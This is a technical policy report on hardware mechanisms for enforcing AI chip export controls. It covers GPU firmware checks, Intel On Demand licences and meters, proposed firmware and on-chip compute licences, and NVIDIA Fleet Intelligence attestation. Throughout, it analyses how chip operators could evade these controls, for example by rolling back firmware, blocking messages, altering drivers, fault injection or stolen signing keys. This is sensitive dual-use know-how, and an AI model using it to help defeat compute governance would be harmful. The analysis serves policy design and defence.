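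An A100 operator could avoid a check in GSP firmware by turning the firmware off or keeping an old version. A B200 operator would have to use GSP firmware, but could load a version from before the check unless the GPU enforced a minimum version. Version 570.144 already supports Blackwell, the B200's generation, so a check first added in version 600 would be missing from some signed versions that a B200 can run.

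NVIDIA could more easily enforce a check on a new generation of chips, because a new generation generally needs firmware written for it. The 2025 patches, for example, had to add a newer firmware version before Nouveau could run Hopper and Blackwell. If the first version NVIDIA releases for a future chip contains the check, and the chip cannot compute without GSP firmware, the operator has no older public version to install. A leaked test version could still let operators bypass the check, as driver 470.05 did with the mining limiter. On chips already in data centres, an operator could avoid the check by refusing the update.

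## Intel On Demand, a licence and meter inside the processor

If a chip leaves the factory locked and needs a signed message to unlock it, an operator can't avoid a check by refusing an update. Intel sold server CPUs with such locks, first as Software Defined Silicon and later as Intel On Demand. The locks had nothing to do with AI rules, but Intel published detailed documentation of the licences and the usage meter.

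Intel's overview lists On Demand for its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors. Customers could buy a permanent licence for a feature or, through companies such as HPE and Lenovo, pay by use. Phoronix's *Intel On Demand Driver Ready To Activate Your Licensed CPU Features* lists features including accelerators for tasks such as encrypting data, and SGX, which protects a program's memory from the rest of the computer. The circuits for these features were already in the chip when the customer bought it.

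### How a licence switches on a feature

The Linux kernel (2022) documentation describes four steps:

1. The administrator writes an *authentication key certificate* to a file that the kernel driver provides. The driver passes it to the CPU, which stores it in memory that keeps its contents without power.
2. The administrator sends a *capability activation payload*, the licence for a feature, in the same way.
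3. The On Demand hardware uses the key certificate to validate the licence. If this succeeds, it updates the CPU's configuration.
4. A cold reboot, which turns the power off completely, activates the feature.

According to Intel (2022), a licence contains a type (one-time or metered), an ID, the processor's unique number and a code for each feature. The signature covers even the spare space after each code, so any change should make the licence invalid. Copying a licence to a second processor should fail too, because the processor's number would not match. Intel mentions that a licence could "potentially migrate from one CPU to another", but doesn't explain how it would be removed from the first CPU.

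The published format has no field for an expiry date or a number of hours. A regulator who wanted to grant 1,000 hours of computing would have to add a field for hours.

The processor also stores a hash of the public key used to check licences. Intel calls this the OEM's key. An OEM is usually a server maker, so a company such as Lenovo may have been able to sign licences for its own customers. The documents don't explain who vouches for the OEM's key, though it was presumably Intel, through something fixed in the processor. The public description of NVIDIA's security processor, the FSP, has a similar gap.

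Each processor counts the keys and licences it has rejected since it was last switched on, and has a three-bit threshold for these failures, which can be at most seven. The register names suggest that a processor that reaches its threshold refuses further attempts until it is restarted. If so, the threshold would slow down anyone who submitted thousands of faulty licences in search of a bug. It makes little difference to someone trying to guess a signature, which is infeasible anyway.

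### The kernel driver as a messenger

The kernel driver plays a small part. According to Box (2022), the Intel engineer who wrote it, its commands "forward the requests to SDSi hardware", which authenticates the licences. The source code in Debian's copy of Linux 6.18.9 (*sdsi.c*) confirms that the driver doesn't check any signatures. It puts the licence in a 1,024-byte mailbox on the processor, adds a command number and waits for a result.

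An operator can rewrite the whole driver. An altered driver could discard a licence or falsely report that an activation had succeeded, but the feature would still be off. If the driver changed the licence, the processor should reject it. Creating a valid licence would require the private signing key, which is not on the server. By contrast, changing the host software was enough to get around NVIDIA's vGPU model check.

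Intel's documentation also allows an "out-of-band agent" to use the mailbox without going through the operating system. On a server, this agent would normally be the management controller, a small separate computer for remote administration. The server's BIOS can block the operating system from installing licences while still letting it read the processor's records. Both options could help a company stop its own users from changing a server, but they give an outside regulator little protection because the operator also controls the BIOS settings and the management controller.

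### What the meter counts

Pay-per-use licences need a record of use. Linux 6.2 added a file called meter_certificate, through which an administrator can read the processor's counters. It contains:

- the processor's unique number
- the length of one counting unit, which is 1,000 milliseconds by default
- a master counter that rises for as long as the CPU has power
- a separate counter for each metered feature.

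Suppose a server has been on for a total of 30 days since it was new. Its master counter reads 2,592,000, and the counter for an encryption feature reads 720,000. The feature has therefore run for 200 of the server's 720 hours. Each counter has 32 bits, so at one unit a second it would take about 136 years to reach its maximum.

The kernel documentation calls the readings "utilization metrics", but the public documents don't define when a feature's counter runs, so a feature that is switched on but idle might or might not add to the total. Either way, the counter measures time rather than work. A company that encrypts ten terabytes in an hour could get the same reading as a company that encrypts one terabyte in the same time. A compute cap based on such a meter would have the same problem as a cap based on clock cycles.

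### Who signs the readings

The published layout of the "certificate" file contains no cryptographic signature, although the name suggests one. Its "signature" field holds only the letters MTDB, which identify the type of data. An outsider therefore cannot verify the numbers from the file alone, since an altered driver could return any numbers.

The processor can provide signed evidence separately. It uses SPDM, an industry standard that lets devices prove their identity and report their state. An outside verifier could check a reading as follows:

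1. The verifier and the processor agree on a version of the standard and on the algorithms.
2. The verifier obtains the processor's certificate chain and challenges the processor to prove that it holds the matching private key.
3. The verifier requests a signed measurement. The processor computes a hash of the memory that stores the meter certificate, and signs it.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the signed hash with its own hash of the meter certificate.

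The processor is therefore the signer, and its certificate chain lets the verifier check where the key came from. The same method works for the *state certificate*, which lists the licences installed on the processor. The verifier has to ask for the signature, because the processor can also send these hashes unsigned.

All these messages can pass through the host, which can interfere with them in different ways:

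| Message | If the operator blocks it | If the operator alters it |
|---|---|---|
| Licence sent to the processor | The feature stays off | The processor rejects the licence |
| Meter certificate from the processor | The seller doesn't learn how long the feature ran | The reading doesn't match the signed hash |
| Signed hash from the processor | The verifier can't confirm the reading | The signature is invalid |

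Linux users may have had trouble obtaining the signed hash. *Intel On Demand* (Box, 2024) proposed adding SPDM requests to the kernel driver, but another developer objected to the type of interface it used. A redesigned version (Box, 2024) had reached its fourth draft by June of that year. The driver in Linux 6.18.9 still has no command for these requests, so an administrator using it could read the meter but could not get the processor to sign the reading. The management controller may have offered another way to get a signed reading.

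### Missing and stale certificates

The processor updates the signed meter certificate only every eight hours, according to Box. A second file, meter_current, gives a live reading, but the processor doesn't sign evidence for it, so an outsider has to trust the operator for any figure newer than the last certificate.

An eight-hour delay would be acceptable for many rules. The cluster of 1,024 H100s in the earlier example performs about 1.2 × 10^22 operations in that time, roughly 1 per cent of its 30-day total. The delay may exist to protect the processor's memory, which can be updated only a limited number of times. Intel's registers indicate when the memory has reached 50, 75 and 90 per cent of that limit. Saving the counters every second would take 86,400 updates a day instead of three.

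It is unclear whether the processor also saves the counters when it loses power. If it doesn't, a compute meter built this way could miss up to eight hours of work at every restart.

A missing certificate is hard to interpret. If a regulator expects a reading every Monday and one week nothing arrives, the operator may be hiding something. There may also be an innocent explanation, such as a processor without metering or a management controller that was using the mailbox. The driver hides the meter file on processors where metering or On Demand is not enabled.

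However, the operator gains little by withholding a single reading. The counters keep a running total, so the next certificate includes the missing week's usage. To hide that usage for good, the operator would have to withhold every later certificate or replace the processor.

A stale certificate is easier to recognise, because the master counter should rise whenever the CPU has power. If the counter rose by only two days in a week, either the server was off for five days or the operator sent an old file. The regulator could find out which by requesting a signed measurement that includes a fresh random number, so that the operator can't reuse an old reply.

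None of the public documents describes a metered feature that turns itself off when nobody collects the readings. Sellers presumably relied on their contracts to enforce collection, much as NVIDIA does for some vGPU licences.

### Off by default and on by default

The licence and the meter give the operator opposite incentives. An operator that has paid for an encryption feature wants the licence to reach the processor intact, because the feature is off without it. Once a metered feature is running, the seller needs a message from the processor, and the operator might save money by blocking it, since the feature stays on either way.

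A rule meant to stop a working chip has the same weakness as the meter. Suppose a government learns that 500 AI chips have reached a banned buyer, and the chipmaker sends the chips a signed order to shut down. The signature prevents forgery, but the buyer controls the network and the kernel driver, so it can discard the order before it reaches the chips.

If the chips had left the factory locked, the smuggler would have needed 500 valid licences to make them useful. Controlling the host would not have helped the buyer, since blocking messages would only have kept the chips locked.

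With a permanent licence, a company could still buy chips honestly, unlock them and later sell them to a banned buyer. On Demand's one-time licences have this limitation because the processor keeps the licence in its own memory. If licences expired, the chips would stop working unless the new owner could renew them. Proposals for compute licences on GPUs are based on this idea.

The lock also has to cover something that the operator can't do without. A Xeon customer without the encryption accelerator could still encrypt data on the processor's ordinary cores, but more slowly. Similarly, if a lock covered only an A100's tensor cores, the operator could still use its ordinary cores, which are about a sixteenth as fast going by the peak rates given earlier. That would make a large training run very expensive but not impossible.

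Chips that are off by default are also riskier for honest customers. A Xeon without an On Demand licence was still a working server, whereas an AI chip that couldn't multiply matrices would be nearly useless. If a fault at the licensing office delayed renewals by a day, a hospital's AI systems could stop working.

### The end of On Demand

Intel archived its public On Demand repository on 10 November 2025, according to TechSpot. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that the company also removed most of the related documents from its website. Intel's newer Xeon 6 processors don't have the feature, according to Killian's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*. The programme therefore appears to be over, although TechRadar notes that Intel made no formal announcement.

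Journalists have suggested mainly commercial reasons. Tom's Hardware describes complaints that customers were paying twice for circuits they already owned. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Data Streaming Accelerator* reports that the largest cloud companies saw little sense in paying extra to enable features on processors they had already bought. Killian compares On Demand with an unpopular 2010 scheme in which Intel sold an upgrade for one of its Pentium processors.

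None of these reports describes anyone forging a licence or falsifying a signed reading. The programme seems to have failed because too few customers wanted it, so its failure is not evidence that the lock was weak.

There is little evidence that the lock was strong. Neither Intel's documents nor the press reports cite an independent security analysis, though one may exist. Killian hoped someone would find a "jailbreak" for the processors, so he apparently knew of none. But attackers may have had little reason to look for one, because the locked features were useful extras and customers who needed them could buy a more expensive processor with everything already enabled.

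A regulator could require locks by law, so the scheme could survive customers' dislike of them. But someone would have to keep issuing licences for as long as the chips were in use. Intel appears to have dropped the On Demand programme, but features that customers have already activated should keep working because its one-time licences need no further messages. Chips with expiring licences would stop working when their last licence ran out, unless another organisation had the keys and the authority to renew it.

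## A proposed compute licence in GPU firmware

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design*, proposed a lock that a chipmaker could add through a firmware update to AI chips that customers already own, whereas Intel built its lock into processors before selling them. CNAS and the RAND Corporation had suggested offline licences in general terms a few months earlier. Petrie worked out the simplest version he could, without tying it to one company's chip.

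In Petrie's design, a chip counts its own clock cycles and stops when it has used up an allowance. The lock works the same way whatever the chip is computing, so Petrie thinks it would probably be simpler to build than NVIDIA's mining limiter. He guessed that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. A cycle count is a poor measure of how much arithmetic a chip has done, but Petrie only wanted to switch chips on or off. The count roughly measures hours of use, which are easy to write into a rule.

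### From a fresh licence to a halted chip

A licence is a small file with three entries: the number of the chip it is for, the number of the licence, and an allowance in clock cycles. A regulator signs the file with a private key. The matching public key is part of the chip's firmware, so an operator can't substitute another key without breaking the chipmaker's signature on that firmware. After secure boot, the chip follows these steps:

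1. It looks in its memory for a licence.
2. It tests whether the licence names this chip, whether the licence number is higher than any it has used before, whether the allowance is reasonable (not negative, for instance), and whether the regulator's signature is valid.
3. If no licence passes, the chip reports an error, requests a licence and does no computing.
4. If a licence passes, the chip permanently records it as used and adds the allowance to a meter.
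5. The chip works normally while the meter counts down.
6. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and returns to step 1.

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. At the clock speed of 1.7 GHz assumed earlier, it would last:

10^15 ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

The 30-day training run on 1,024 H100s in the earlier example takes about 4.4 × 10^15 cycles on each chip, so each chip would need five licences and the cluster would need 5,120. Petrie expects operators to automate most of the licensing work.

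The chip records the licence as used before it does the work, so the operator loses whatever is left of the allowance in a power cut. Intel's meter records use afterwards, so a power cut might erase the record of up to eight hours of use. Recording use in advance is safer for the regulator, but honest operators lose part of a licence whenever they switch a chip off.

### The shortage of one-time fuses

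The record of used licences has to survive a power cut, and the operator must not be able to rewrite it. Ordinary flash memory is unsuitable because the operator could restore an old copy of the record. Signing the record would not prevent this, since the old copy's signature would still be valid. Petrie suggests storing the record in the same kind of one-way fuses that rollback protection uses. Recording each new licence blows at least one fuse, so 100 unused fuses can record at most 100 licences.

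Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of fuse bits to spare. For a chip that runs continuously for five years, or 1,825 days, 100 bits would mean:

1,825 ÷ 100 ≈ 18 days per licence

| Unused fuse bits | Length of each licence | Cycles per licence at 1.7 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 61 days | 8.9 × 10^15 |
| 100 | 18 days | 2.7 × 10^15 |
| 300 | 6 days | 8.9 × 10^14 |
| 2,000 | 22 hours | 1.3 × 10^14 |

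Petrie's example of 10^15 cycles would need about 268 bits. With only 100 bits, a smuggler who obtained a chip and a fresh licence for it could use it for 18 days. In that time, 16,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak rate would perform about 10^25 operations, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. A chip that arrived without a fresh licence would not run, because switching it off for transport would have wiped its remaining allowance.

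Restarts use up fuses as well. *Part II* of Petrie and Aarne's (2025) report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees describes how Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s and had 466 interruptions in 54 days. If each interruption had forced Meta to switch off one eight-GPU server, an average chip would lose about eight licences to restarts over five years at that rate, which 100 fuses could cover. If Meta had instead switched off the whole cluster each time, every chip would have used up 100 fuses in less than 12 days. A chip with no fuses left couldn't record another licence, so the regulator would need a way to deal with chips that ran out early.

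Petrie also describes a version for chips without suitable memory. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing random data and the regulator signs a reply, so the chip needs no record of past licences. But somebody has to exchange messages with the regulator at every start, which would be inconvenient in a data centre deliberately cut off from outside networks.

### Threats and countermeasures

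Petrie is most concerned about attacks that an operator could cheaply repeat on thousands of chips. To stop operators from reverting to old signed firmware, which lacks the lock, he proposes raising the chip's rollback counter when they install the update.

A later release could still have a security hole. Petrie would have the chipmaker test each release thoroughly, fix any hole found, and tell owners to install the fix and raise the counter. An operator who was using the hole would ignore that instruction, and the regulator couldn't pressure the operator by withholding licences, because the operator would no longer need them.

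An operator might also try to reuse a licence. The fuses prevent this on the same chip, and the chip number prevents it on other chips, as long as the operator can't change that number. Each H100 already has a unique key in its fuses that could identify it.

Tampering with the meter would require physical access to the chip, for example to interfere with the signals it counts. Petrie suggests comparing several readings and cancelling the rest of the licence if they disagree. Without this penalty, an operator could keep trying until an attempt succeeded. But a faulty sensor could also trigger it, and an honest operator could then lose up to 18 days of computing and use up one more fuse. Petrie also considers delaying the penalty by a random time to make it harder for an attacker to learn what triggered it, but he calls this risky because the delay itself might be exploitable.

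Two further threats concern the link between the meter and the rest of the chip. An operator might use the chip without triggering the comparison between the meter and the allowance, or might disable the mechanism that halts the chip. To counter the first threat, Petrie recommends tying the comparison to operations that occur often and are difficult to turn off. For the second, he says only that the defences will depend on the implementation, which makes this the least developed part of the design.

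Anyone who stole the regulator's private key could write valid licences for every chip. Petrie proposes requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of an approved group, such as two-thirds, so that one theft would not be enough. If thieves obtained enough keys, the chipmaker would have to replace the public keys in the firmware, and operators using forged licences would have a strong reason to refuse that update too.

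The chipmaker's signing key is just as sensitive, because a thief could use it to sign firmware that lacks the lock. An employee could also add a backdoor to an official release. Requiring more regulators to sign licences would not prevent either attack.

Finally, an operator could stockpile licences in case the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators require attestation that a chip has used its earlier licences before they issue more. Regulators would still have to decide how many spares to allow. With one 18-day licence in use and one in reserve, a chip could keep running for up to 36 days after a regulator stopped issuing licences to its owner. With no reserve, it would stop whenever a renewal arrived late.

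### Which processor could do each job

Petrie regards three security features as essential: signature checks on firmware, rollback protection, and non-volatile memory that an attacker can't easily change. He inferred that the H100 has all three because an NVIDIA product brief mentions secure boot, rollback protection and key revocation. But the brief attributes these features to the CEC, the separate microcontroller on the circuit board. The memory Petrie had in mind may therefore be outside the GPU, where an operator with tools could reach it more easily.

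NVIDIA has said that data-centre products sold without that microcontroller keep their rollback protection, which suggests that the GPU has a version counter of its own. It doesn't show whether the counter has room for licences. The GPU's internal processors could divide the work roughly as follows:

| Job | Likely location | What public documents leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Check the firmware at start-up | The FSP and the code it starts | Whether the GPU enforces a minimum version of GSP firmware |
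| Check the licence | GSP | Where the chip would store licences waiting for use |
| Record the licence as used | Fuses, written by the FSP or GSP | How many are free, and whether firmware can blow them after sale |
| Count cycles | A hardware counter read by the GSP | Whether the host can stop or reset the counter |
| Halt the chip | GSP | Whether it can reliably stop a job that is already running |

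Some features of the FSP look useful for recording used licences. According to the Linux kernel documentation, it can read and change device settings without a firmware update. Each setting has one value for the current session and another that the GPU stores in InfoROM memory and applies at later starts. The values have 16 bits, so one could count up to 65,535 licences, far more than a chip would need. But a count of used licences must never go down, and settings such as error correction have to be changeable in both directions. The documentation doesn't mention a setting that can only increase, or explain how well InfoROM resists an operator who tries to restore its old contents.

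A meter on the GSP would need a counter that the host can't configure. Petrie and Aarne quote a description of the GSP as having access to everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. If that is accurate, the GSP should be able to halt the chip. But a training run opens its channels at the start, so firmware that only blocked new channels would let the current run finish. To prevent that, it would have to close existing channels, stop the hardware scheduler or cut the clock speed.

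The A100 can run without GSP firmware, and the H100, which is Petrie's example, probably can too. The update would therefore also have to change an earlier stage of the boot process, so that the GPU could not compute until the GSP had started with the lock in place. The FSP might be able to enforce this on an H100, but no public document shows that it can.

### Getting the update onto chips

The chipmaker can install the firmware and raise the version counter on new chips in the factory. Operators decide whether to update the chips they already own. The update would make chips that now work without licences require them, so operators would need some other reason to install it.

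Petrie suggests that governments could compel the update by law where they have the power. Elsewhere, the US export-control agency could require it for a presumption of approval on future chip purchases, or the chipmaker could require it for warranty coverage. A cloud company that buys thousands of GPUs a year would probably comply, but a buyer of smuggled chips has no warranty or approval to lose and may be outside the reach of American law. The update would therefore be least likely to reach the chips that matter most for export controls.

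The licence could still make future smuggling harder. A company that secretly sold updated chips would have to keep applying for licences as though it still had them, but an inspector who counted its chips could discover that some were missing. The regulator could then stop issuing licences for those chips.

The regulator would need proof that each operator had installed the update. The attestation report would have to show that the version counter had risen, because an operator could produce a report showing the new firmware and then reinstall the old version. Petrie was not sure that existing reports include the counter's value, and hoped the chipmaker could add it as another field.

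Chipmakers need a motive too, and Petrie suggests letting them sell locked chips to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude. This depends on governments trusting the lock. O'Gara and colleagues think governments might need extremely high confidence to roll back controls, and would probably still want other layers of defence. They see a more modest benefit in reliable mechanisms, which could make governments less likely to extend the controls to more countries.

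Petrie would not let chipmakers decide who gets a licence, because they might approve doubtful applications to avoid bad publicity. They could still deliver the licences through their existing servers. An operator with an isolated data centre could email a list of chip numbers and carry the licences in by hand. Petrie also recommends that outside researchers try to break the system before its release, and that chipmakers pay people who report flaws. These payments would give the companies a financial reason to build the system well.

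The share of chips without the lock would fall as operators bought new chips with it. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that the total computing power of installed NVIDIA chips grows about 2.3 times a year. If that growth continued, the chips installed today would provide about 43 per cent of the total after one year, 19 per cent after two and 8 per cent after three, even if nobody retired any. But those chips would still exist, and a banned laboratory might need only a few thousand of them.

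### Firmware compared with purpose-built hardware

The flexible guarantees that Petrie and Aarne propose go further than a licence. Their system would check claims about what an AI developer is computing, using a processor that monitors the chip and an enclosure that reveals or responds to tampering. They considered whether existing processors on the chip could do the monitoring. NVIDIA reportedly puts 10 to 40 small programmable cores in each GPU, and some of them make up the GSP.

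Petrie and Aarne call processors on the AI chip "especially promising" because they have direct access to the chip's state and are on the same piece of silicon, which makes their signals harder to alter. Reusing them would also make deployment much easier. The main drawbacks are that outsiders would need the chipmaker to sign the firmware and that auditors would struggle to verify code running on a secret design. A separate processor could be small and open to inspection. Governments that distrust each other might insist on one, but a government regulating its own companies might not.

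Where a check can run also depends on how much computing power it needs. A monitoring processor would need roughly 1/192 of a Blackwell chip's computing power to repeat the work of one of the chip's 192 main compute units. That is probably far too much for a small control processor, but checking a signature every 18 days and counting down cycles is easy by comparison.

Petrie and Aarne suggest combining a simple lock with more detailed checks elsewhere. A regulator would renew a licence only after auditors had received evidence that the operator's recent work followed the rules. The evidence could come from software on the host's CPU, backed by hardware attestation. That software can't stop an operator from running a different program instead, but an operator who sent no evidence would soon lose its licence. The lock would discourage operators from opting out, which the other checks in a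 GPU server can't do by themselves.

New hardware would take much longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantees would displace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a chipmaker started work. Petrie therefore presents the firmware lock as a first step. Regulators could keep the same licence files and approval process when better-protected chips became available.

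### Spreading the lock across a new chip

Even if the firmware works as intended, the whole lock may depend on a few checks inside the chip. Petrie and Aarne note that attackers with physical access have made some devices accept altered firmware by disturbing the power supply while the device checked the firmware's signature. Designers can guard against this, but an attacker who got past the check would control everything the firmware does.

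Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a replacement without such single points of failure. A future AI chip would contain thousands of small "security blocks", each of which controls some essential circuit, such as a switch that routes data across the chip. A block would work like this:

1. When the chip receives power, the block's allowance is zero and its circuit doesn't work.
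2. The block generates a random number, which the operator passes to the licensing authority.
3. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block verifies the signature with a public key built into its wiring, and increases its allowance.
5. The allowance falls by one with each operation that the block permits. At zero, the circuit stops.

The random number replaces the fuses as a defence against reused licences. The blocks contain no secret for an attacker to extract, since they need only a public key to verify a signature. Petrie estimates that each block would need about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100.

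To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them. As an invented example, suppose that an attacker can disable one block safely 99 per cent of the time and has to disable 1,000. If the attempts are independent, the chance of getting through all of them without damage is:

0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.00004

That is about one chip in 23,000. Petrie is mainly concerned about a secret project with a budget of around $1 billion that tries to unlock at least 10,000 chips. At these odds, physical attacks on that scale would be hopeless.

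The calculation doesn't apply to a fault that all the blocks share. If somebody stole the authority's signing key or found a flaw in the common design, 10,000 blocks would give no more protection than one. Petrie suggests mixing several designs on each chip, with different signature algorithms, and using different keys for different batches of chips. Some blocks could use a counter instead of random numbers, which would take about 2,000 one-time bits per block for daily licences over five years. Others could compare part of a long stored secret and use no cryptography. But auditors would have more to check, and only some of the designs would keep the advantage of storing no secrets.

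The proposal can't help with chips already in use. It also needs a chipmaker willing to change its designs, and outsiders would have to photograph the circuits of sample chips to confirm that the blocks are present and correct. Each renewal would send about 10 kilobytes of random-looking data out of the chip, which might worry operators of isolated data centres because they couldn't easily tell whether it contained anything else.

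### The risk that a lock stops the wrong chips

Any control that can disable smuggled chips could also disable chips in legitimate use. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American policy group, makes this objection in a critique of the Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, and names offline licensing among the controls it fears lawmakers might require. American companies, government agencies and allies use the same chips as the intended targets. An attacker who found a flaw in the control could disable those chips, which could endanger lives if they supported health care or critical infrastructure and had no backup. The group adds that the flaw could remain in old chips for years after it was fixed in newer ones.

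It compares such controls with the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. Officials said the chip was secure, but in 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a serious design flaw in the access feature. Only one commercial phone used the chip. The comparison is imperfect, because the Clipper chip let the government read private messages, while a compute licence doesn't reveal what a GPU is computing. But the episode shows that official assurances are poor evidence that a mandatory control is secure.

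The objection is strongest against a control that accepts an order to shut down, because an attacker who could forge the order could stop many chips at once. Under Petrie's proposal, chips stop when their licence expires, so an attacker would have to prevent renewals, for example by cutting off the licensing authority or destroying its keys. Petrie acknowledges that losing all the keys would permanently disable the chips. He recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places and, in an emergency, delivering licences by satellite or on physical storage devices.

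Longer licences would give owners more time before their chips stopped if the authority were attacked. If every chip had one unused 18-day licence in reserve, honest owners would have at least 18 days, but so would smugglers who obtained the chips with those licences. A one-day reserve would make diverted chips nearly worthless, but hospitals would then depend on an office that could hardly ever close. No licence length removes this conflict, though regulators could give longer licences to owners they trust.

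Another reply is that chipmakers already have some of this power. NVIDIA signs the firmware its GPUs need, so anyone who stole its signing key could probably write an update that disabled them. But owners can decline an update or test it on one server first. A licensed chip would stop working unless the authority renewed its licence, so owners would depend on the authority continuously.

O'Gara and colleagues accept that central control over chips would attract attackers and that governments could misuse it. They would limit the controls to the riskiest hardware and exempt products such as gaming GPUs. By one estimate they cite, high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023. On that basis, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy exaggerates when it warns that attackers could make all American semiconductors useless. But the share of chips understates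 the possible damage, because many other businesses can depend on a small number of data-centre chips through cloud services.

Requiring several independent parties to approve licences would make it harder for one government to abuse the system or for one stolen key to break it. It could also make renewals less reliable. If two of three governments had to sign every licence, a dispute among them could stop chips from working in all three countries.

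A less drastic lock would, like NVIDIA's vGPU software, slow an unlicensed chip instead of stopping it. O'Gara and colleagues also mention restricting a single function, such as transferring data to memory. If an expired licence restricted only the links between GPUs, a hospital could probably keep running a small model on one chip, while a large training run would become very slow. That would reduce the harm from a failed renewal, but smuggled chips would remain useful for any work that fits on a single GPU.

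## Fleet Intelligence, an operator-installed agent that carries signed evidence

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence is a monitoring service that can't disable chips. It consists of a user-space agent on each GPU server and a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. The company announced it in 2025 as an optional aid to maintenance. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said that *neoclouds* (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States would have to use it.

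A user-space agent alone offers little protection against a dishonest operator. But on NVIDIA's newest GPUs, Fleet Intelligence also delivers the GPU's signed attestation report, so an outsider can rely on at least a few facts.

### What the agent collects

The operator installs the agent as an ordinary Linux package or through Kubernetes, a system for managing programs on many servers. NVIDIA's *Architecture* explains that the agent takes its GPU readings from DCGM and NVML, the monitoring tools that operators already use, and also reads the state of the host's processor, memory, disk and network. By default, the agent sends data to NVIDIA every minute and updates its inventory of the server every hour. NVIDIA's service looks for faults, overheating and idle GPUs, and the customer sees the results on a dashboard.

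The agent is read-only. When NVIDIA first announced the service, it said the software could not change a GPU's setup or operation. A GPU therefore runs at full speed whatever the agent reports, and even when the agent isn't running.

NVIDIA publishes the agent's source code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify and redistribute it. The code builds on GPUd, an open-source monitoring tool, according to the README for version 1.2.1 (NVIDIA, 2026). Operators worried about sending business secrets to NVIDIA can read the code, or first have the agent write a sample of its data to a local file. But an operator could also edit the code to deceive NVIDIA, and the company's manuals don't describe any way for the cloud service to tell an edited agent from the original.

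The operator can also switch off much of the agent without editing anything. NVIDIA's *Configuration*, a page of the agent's manual, lists separate settings for metrics, events, machine information, the inventory and attestation. The operator can leave out readings such as power or temperature, or send data only once a day. According to NVIDIA's *Usage*, the operator can remove a server from the service, which deletes the agent's credentials and stops it from sending data.

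These settings are sensible in software that customers run for their own benefit. If a rule required the software, most of them would let operators avoid participating, so the rule would have to state which ones must stay on. The requirement could be quite narrow. For example, a cloud company that doesn't want NVIDIA to know how busy its GPUs are could turn those readings off while leaving attestation on. A regulator would lose only data that it couldn't trust anyway.

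### One integrity check, step by step

The signed evidence comes from what NVIDIA calls an integrity check. NVIDIA's documents describe most of the steps:

1. The agent starts a check, by default once every 24 hours. The customer can also request one at any time.
2. The agent obtains a *nonce*, a random number for a single use. It stores an address for nonces when it joins the service, so the number presumably comes from NVIDIA's cloud.
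3. The agent requests measurements of the GPU's firmware and settings. The request goes through NVML and the kernel driver.
4. The GPU signs the measurements with a key held inside the chip, and returns them with its certificates.
5. The agent sends this evidence over an encrypted connection to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service.
6. That service fetches the reference values that NVIDIA has published for genuine products and compares them with the measurements.
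7. Fleet Intelligence receives a pass or a fail and shows it on the dashboard.

NVIDIA verifies the evidence in its own cloud, where the operator can't edit the code. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, the attestation service signs its result, so an operator couldn't change a fail into a pass even if the result came back through the host. The reference values are also signed, according to the same document, and the verifier can check whether NVIDIA has revoked the certificate behind a signature and reject the values if it has.

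The integrity check may cover less than a regulator would want. NVIDIA says that it generates the reference values when it builds a card's vBIOS, the start-up firmware stored on the card, but GSP firmware comes with the driver. If the check covers only the vBIOS, a GPU could pass while running GSP firmware that predates a licence check. *Architecture Overview* describes the reference values as covering "hardware and software", so the check may cover GSP firmware too.

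NVIDIA also says a pass confirms that the configuration is up to date, but it doesn't say how old a genuine version can be before the check fails. Fleet Intelligence separately checks each server against NVIDIA's list of known security flaws. This could reveal outdated software, although some of the version numbers it uses probably come from the host.

The default interval leaves long gaps between checks. A GPU that passes at nine on Monday could leave the building at noon, and the next scheduled check would be on Tuesday. The operator can shorten the interval to as little as five minutes. Hourly checks would shorten the gaps considerably and should add little work for a server that already sends telemetry every minute.

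### What the GPU signs and what the host reports

Most of what appears on the dashboard doesn't come from an integrity check, and the GPU signs none of it. An operator who controls the host can interfere with the two kinds of data to very different degrees:

| Evidence | Withhold? | Alter? | Replay an old copy? | Forge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU's identity and firmware measurements, signed by the GPU | Yes | No | No, if the verifier requires a fresh nonce | Only with a GPU's private key |
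| Power, temperature, utilisation and errors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inventory of hardware and software | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Signal that the agent is running | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Location label | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The nonce prevents replay only if the verifier chooses it and requires the reply to contain it. NVIDIA's *Introduction*, a manual for its attestation command-line tool, shows that the tool can take a nonce from the user and also evaluate evidence saved in a file. Saved evidence is useful for testing, but it can't prove that a GPU is still there.

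Researchers have published physical attacks that extract attestation keys from server CPUs, so a skilled enough operator who has the hardware might be able to forge signed evidence too.

A regulator could use Fleet Intelligence to confirm that a particular chip exists and has the expected firmware, but not to enforce a cap on computing, because the telemetry is unsigned.

An extra signature on the final document doesn't change this. According to the *Fleet Intelligence* release notes, customers have been able to request an inventory report as a PDF digitally signed by NVIDIA since version 1.5. An inspector who receives one can verify that NVIDIA produced it and that the customer hasn't edited it since. But if the host sent a false utilisation figure, the PDF would contain that figure with a valid signature.

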